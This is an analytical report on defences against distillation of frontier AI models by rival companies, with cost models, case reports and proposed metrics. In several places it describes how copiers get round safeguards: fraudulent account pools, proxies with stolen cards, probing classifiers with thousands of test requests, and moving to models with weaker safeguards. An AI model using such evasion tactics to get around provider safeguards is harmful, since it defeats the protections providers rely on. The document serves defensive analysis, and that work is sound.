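Public accusations and government warnings do not seem to have stopped anyone. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot in February 2026, and the campaigns it attributed to them that summer were many times larger. Alibaba's campaign began in May, within weeks of NSTM-4 and the unanimous committee vote. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for about 17 months when Anthropic observed its campaign in June. Better detection may account for part of the increase, and the campaigns might have grown faster without the threats.

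Technical defences have more evidence in their favour. On 26 November Reuters reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Unnamed sources also expected delays at Moonshot, with the gap between its major models growing from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

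This evidence is weak because it comes from a few anonymous people, large models often run late, and a company may prefer to blame American restrictions for its own problems. But the timing helps to separate the causes. The chip rule took effect only on 19 November, after the delay had begun, so it is unlikely to explain most of the delay.

Moonshot also switched to copying Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy, Constantin reported in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). The safeguards had slowed its work, according to a person familiar with the company, but Google's and Meta's latest releases were attractive substitutes. In terms of the inequality, OpenAI and Anthropic raised the cost of copying their own models, but Moonshot still found it worthwhile to copy others. A company that feared a penalty for distillation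 would have had less reason to switch, since the penalty would apply whichever American model it copied.

Threats of sanctions may have worked better against Chinese hacking a decade ago. The US indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014 for stealing companies' secrets, and in 2015 it signalled that sanctions were close. That September the two governments agreed not to support commercial cyber theft. The security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen sharply. However, the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and China was reorganising its military in the same period. In late 2018 a senior NSA official said that China had broken the agreement.

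Providers could make the effect of penalties easier to judge by publishing how many extraction attempts they attribute to each company every month. If the government then sanctioned one company, and its attempts fell at every provider while those of companies facing no new threat did not fall similarly, that would suggest deterrence. A fall at only one provider would more likely mean that the company had switched to another provider, or that the provider had stopped detecting its attempts.

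## What the defences achieve together

Penalties have not yet made copying risky, so most of a provider's protection still comes from technical defences, and providers use several at once. Blocking wastes some of the copier's requests, bans shorten the life of each account, and hidden reasoning makes each exchange less useful for training. How much these defences achieve together depends on how the copier responds.

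### The cost of a usable exchange

Suppose a copier needs *N* usable exchanges, meaning exchanges it can train on, and a share *s* of its requests produces one. Each request costs *c*, each new account costs *a*, and an account makes *m* requests before the provider bans it. The copier has to send *N*/*s* requests. Each costs *c* plus a share of the price of the account, *a*/*m*, so the total cost is

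(*N*/*s*)(*c* + *a*/*m*)

With invented figures of *N* = 1 million, *c* = $0.05 and *a* = $20, the total is 1,000,000 × ($0.05 + $0.004) = $54,000 if every request succeeds and each account lasts for 5,000 requests. If the provider blocks nine requests in ten and bans accounts after 500 requests, the total rises to 10,000,000 × ($0.05 + $0.04) = $900,000.

The table shows the effects of blocking and bans separately. It also includes a case where the copier pays for accounts but not for requests, because Anthropic reports that proxy networks often use stolen cards and API keys.

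| Copier | No defences | Blocking only | Faster bans only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 5 cents per request | $54,000 | $540,000 | $90,000 | $900,000 |
| Pays nothing per request | $4,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |

Faster bans raise costs by only two-thirds for a copier that pays for its requests, because it spends much more on requests than on accounts. A copier that steals its requests spends money only on accounts, so the same bans multiply its costs by ten.

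A provider might also charge for requests it blocks, to make copying more expensive. In the model, if blocked requests were free, the paying copier would spend $50,000 on its million successful requests and $400,000 on accounts, or $450,000 in total. Charging full price for blocked requests doubles the total to $900,000.

Hiding the reasoning affects *N*, the number of exchanges the copier needs. If an exchange with summarised reasoning taught the student half as much as one with the full trace, the copier would need 2 million exchanges, and the cost would double again to $1.8 million. But a student trained on summaries may stop improving at a lower level than one trained on full traces, however many exchanges it sees, in which case hiding the trace also limits the copy's quality.

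### When one change defeats several defences

In the first row of the table, blocking multiplies the cost by 10 and faster bans multiply it by 1.67, so together they multiply it by 16.7. The effects multiply this way only because the example treats *s* and *m* as independent. In practice they often aren't, since blocked requests are one of the main reasons a provider bans an account.

Suppose the provider bans an account after 450 blocked requests. When the classifier blocks nine requests in ten, each account lasts for 500 requests, as before. If the copier finds a way of asking that gets past the classifier nine times in ten, it defeats both blocking and bans, because only the one request in ten that is blocked counts towards a ban. Each account then lasts for 4,500 requests, and the total cost falls from $900,000 to about $60,000, close to what the copier would have paid with no defences.

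Copiers do look for techniques that get past the defences. Anthropic describes a company that sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different technique for obtaining Claude's reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the company then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked. At 5 cents a request, the experiment would have cost about $600. A low average success rate therefore gives little protection if the copier can find the exceptions cheaply and repeat them.

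How much the copier collects depends on how quickly the provider notices and fixes the problem. If the copier sends 100,000 requests a day and 90% succeed, it collects 180,000 usable exchanges if the fix takes two days and 1.26 million if it takes two weeks.

A copier can also avoid several defences by buying transcripts from an intermediary, because it then doesn't have to pass an identity check, get past a classifier or replace banned accounts. A copier that reconstructs the reasoning from ordinary answers doesn't have to extract the hidden trace, so classifiers that look for attempts to extract it won't detect the copying.

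A provider therefore gains more from defences that fail for different reasons. If it had also linked the copier's accounts through their payments and banned them after 500 requests, whatever the wording, the new technique would have lowered the cost to $100,000 instead of $60,000. The provider would still have lost much of its protection, but it would have kept the evidence it needs to find the rest of the network.

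### Small copiers, large companies and time

With $100,000, a copier could collect about 1.85 million usable exchanges from the undefended service, but only about 111,000 from the defended one. That difference could easily end a small start-up's attempt, but a company that trains leading models might hardly notice it. The full $900,000 is about a sixth of DeepSeek's disputed $5.6 million training cost. Blocking 99% of requests instead of 90% would matter more because it would raise the bill to $9 million, but a large company could still pay that.

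The delay the defences cause may matter more to such a company than the expense. Without them, it needs 200 accounts to collect a million exchanges. With them, it needs 10 million requests at 500 per account, or 20,000 accounts. If its suppliers can open 200 accounts a day, and it uses up each account's requests quickly, collection takes 100 days instead of one. The company can offer suppliers more money, but they still have to find enough identities and payment cards that the provider will accept.

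A copy also loses value while the copier waits. Suppose it would be worth $50 million today and loses $5 million a month as better models appear. A delay of about 100 days then costs the copier roughly $16 million, about 19 times the $846,000 that the defences added to the cost of collection. In the deterrence inequality, *V* − *C* > *pF*, the delay lowers *V* by much more than the defences raise *C*.

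MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release suggests that copiers value speed. Anthropic detected that campaign while MiniMax was still training its own model, when an interruption could still affect the finished product. Delay hurts a company less if it has already stored enough exchanges to train its next model.

### Anthropic's October 2026 result

The best public evidence on how defences work together against real copiers comes from Anthropic. On 12 October 2026 it reported the combined effect of its controls on reasoning traces, its two-stage classifier, and the usage limits, charges and bans that follow repeated extraction attempts. The classifier runs on models including Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. According to 许, its false-positive rate is close to that of the safeguard that stops Claude from helping with biological weapons.

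Anthropic described the reduction of 90 to 99% as "early evidence". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) explains that the figure comes from Anthropic's own estimates of the reasoning tokens that identified distillers extracted on its platform. The figure therefore excludes ordinary answers, transcripts bought from intermediaries and campaigns that Anthropic missed.

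At the low end of the range, a copier keeps 10% of the data, ten times as much as the 1% left at the high end. If the reduction applied equally to exchanges, a campaign the size of Alibaba's, with 151 million, would still yield 15 million at the low end and 1.5 million at the high end. Even the smaller figure is nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. The comparison is rough, because reasoning tokens and exchanges are different units and many of Alibaba's exchanges were probably unsuitable for training. Still, a very large campaign could lose 99% of its data and have enough left to be useful.

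The total also depends on both the number of attempts and how much reasoning each one yields. It would fall by 90% if copiers made half as many attempts and got a fifth as much reasoning from each. It would also fall by 90% if copiers made a tenth as many attempts because they had moved to another company's model, even if Anthropic's safeguards were no better at stopping each attempt. Both outcomes protect Claude, but in the second case copiers may be collecting as much data as before from the other model. Separate figures for attempts and yield would distinguish the two cases.

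According to Radar Digital, Anthropic acknowledges it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the full set of protections. It also doesn't know how long the results will last. Copiers had little time to adapt to some of the measures, which were only weeks old, but the 12,000-request experiment suggests that they will try.

Even so, a fall of this size is significant because it occurred in live traffic from copiers who had good reason to keep trying. Later reports that Z.ai faced delays and Moonshot changed its targets are also consistent with the defences having made copying harder, though they come from anonymous sources.

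### Moving to other accounts, models and providers

When a defence stops one route, a copier can look for another, and the campaigns Anthropic disclosed include several kinds of displacement.

Anthropic says that Alibaba's first pool contained nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, set up with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and relays that made their traffic appear to come from home internet connections. When Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. Replacing 5,000 accounts at an invented price of $20 each would cost $100,000. At 5 cents each, the campaign's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.6 million, so losing the pool would have added little more than 1% to the bill. Having a spare pool also saves the time needed to open new accounts. Because banned accounts are so easy to replace, Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts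 to an organisation and act against all of them together.

MiniMax switched models within a day because a better one had appeared, so the switch is not evidence that it was avoiding a defence. But the speed suggests that its collection software needed little or no modification to work with a new model. A defence on one model would delay such a company very little if an equally good model lacked that defence.

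Zhipu is the clearest case of a copier switching to models with weaker safeguards. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, whose safeguards restrict help with hacking. According to Anthropic, these safeguards degraded Zhipu's attempts until it gave up. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The other company's model solved the security challenges, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded its answers.

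Fable's safeguards exist mainly to prevent misuse, but they thus also worked as a defence against copying. Zhipu still obtained worked solutions to security problems from another source. These may have been worse than Fable's would have been, and switching sources may have delayed Zhipu. Measuring how much the safeguards reduced the skills Zhipu acquired would require comparing models trained on each set of solutions.

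### Why the least protected provider matters

Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, and a usable exchange costs a copier 90 cents from the first, 60 cents from the second and 6 cents from the third. The copier will buy from the third, which is the least protected. Copying becomes ten times as expensive if that company raises the copier's cost to 60 cents, but no more expensive if the best-protected company raises it from 90 cents to $9.

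The same applies to one company's products. An older model with weaker safeguards can be the easiest source of data, as can a cloud platform that checks its customers less carefully. Zhipu turned to Opus 4.6, which neither 许 nor Radar Digital names among the models that have Anthropic's new classifier, though neither gives a complete list.

Models are rarely exact substitutes, so a defence still gives some protection when it drives a copier to another model. Suppose a student model would score 80% on a coding test if it learned from the best model and 72% if it learned from the next best. A defence that pushes the copier to the weaker model keeps the student's score eight points lower. That gap shrinks as other models catch up. A copier can also run a model with downloadable parameters on its own machines, where no provider can block requests or ban accounts, so API defences can protect only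 the extra gain from learning from a closed model instead of the best downloadable one.

The provider best placed to make copying harder may have little reason to do so. It would pay for the defences, annoy some of its customers and lose the copiers' fees, while much of the benefit would go to competitors whose models copiers were using as cheaper sources of data or hoped to match. 许 reports that Anthropic acknowledged this problem, saying that industry incentives often favour doing nothing. Anthropic published its methods partly to persuade other developers, platforms and inference services (companies that run models for others) that effective defences are possible. Helping the least protected of them reach a reasonable minimum could do more than further improving the defences of the best-protected company.

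### Measures that would make claims comparable

Providers currently measure their progress differently, so their results can't be compared directly. In OpenAI's tests, O'Shei reports, the success rate of simulated attacks that tried to extract reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% to 0.2%, a 270-fold reduction. Anthropic estimated that the amount of reasoning real copiers obtained fell 10- to 100-fold. OpenAI's larger figure therefore doesn't show that its defences improved more.

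Five measures would make such claims easier to compare.

| Measure | How a provider could estimate it | What other figures can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usable tokens obtained | Count the tokens in successful extractions and ordinary answers that a copier could train on, and add an estimate for missed campaigns | A low success rate can still yield a lot of data if there are enough attempts |
| Cost per usable token | Pay an outside team to collect data and divide its spending by the usable tokens | A block may cost the copier almost nothing |
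| Months of delay | Time how long the team takes to collect a fixed amount | A rich copier may care little about cost |
| Ability of a student trained on what leaks | Train a student on the team's data and compare it with one trained on undefended outputs and one without distillation | Much less data may make the student only slightly worse |
| Harm to customers | Measure wrongly blocked requests, mistaken bans, extra work and lost customers | A service that refuses everyone would prevent all copying |

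The tests would have to follow the same rules at each company, including the same budget, time limit and student model. The team should also be free to change its methods, switch to older models and buy transcripts, as real copiers do. Otherwise the results would only measure resistance to copiers who don't adapt. The student should receive the same reinforcement learning in each comparison, because reinforcement learning can erase differences that are visible immediately after distillation.

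Prices on the proxy market could provide an outside check on cost because providers do not set them. If a provider's defences make access harder to supply, proxy networks should charge more relative to the official price, although prices can also change for other reasons, such as a new supply of stolen cards.

If providers published detailed results, copiers would know which company to target. Providers could instead give the details to an independent auditor and publish only broad ranges, such as whether collecting a standard dataset takes days, weeks or months.

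### Choosing the next improvement

Suppose a provider has a well-protected new model and an older one with weaker safeguards, and data from both is about equally useful. The provider asks an outside team to collect training data through its API as cheaply as possible. The team chooses the older model, where half its requests succeed and each account lasts for 1,000 requests. The team can open 200 accounts a day at $20 each and pays 5 cents per request.

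The provider considers three improvements:

- A stricter classifier for the new model would leave the cheaper route through the older model unchanged.
- Extending the new model's existing classifier to the older model would reduce the success rate there to one in ten and the life of an account to 500 requests.
- Checking the identity of every new customer would raise the price of an account to $100 and limit the team to 50 accounts a day.

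The table compares them, again with invented figures. The student scores 55% on a coding test before distillation.

| Improvement | Cost of a million usable exchanges | Time to collect them | Usable exchanges in 30 days | Student's score on that data | Harm to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $140,000 | 10 days | 3 million | 70% | – |
| Stricter classifier on new model | $140,000 | 10 days | 3 million | 70% | 0.02% more legitimate requests blocked |
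| Existing classifier on older model | $900,000 | 100 days | 300,000 | 62% | 0.02% more legitimate requests blocked |
| Identity checks for everyone | $300,000 | 40 days | 750,000 | 66% | 3% of new customers give up |

The provider should extend its existing classifier to the older model. This causes the greatest delay and the largest fall in the student's score, and it affects far fewer customers than universal identity checks. With a stricter classifier on the new model, the copier would collect just as much data as before, even though the classifier might do well in a test of that model alone.

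The best option reduces the data collected by 90% but prevents only about half of the student's 15-point gain. A provider that counted only tokens would not see how much of the gain remains.

Before paying for another classifier, the provider should also check the price of transcripts. If an intermediary sold suitable ones for 30 cents each, a copier could buy a million for $300,000 without opening an account. The provider should then focus next on finding the intermediaries that supply them, because raising the cost of direct collection above $900,000 would not make buying transcripts more expensive.
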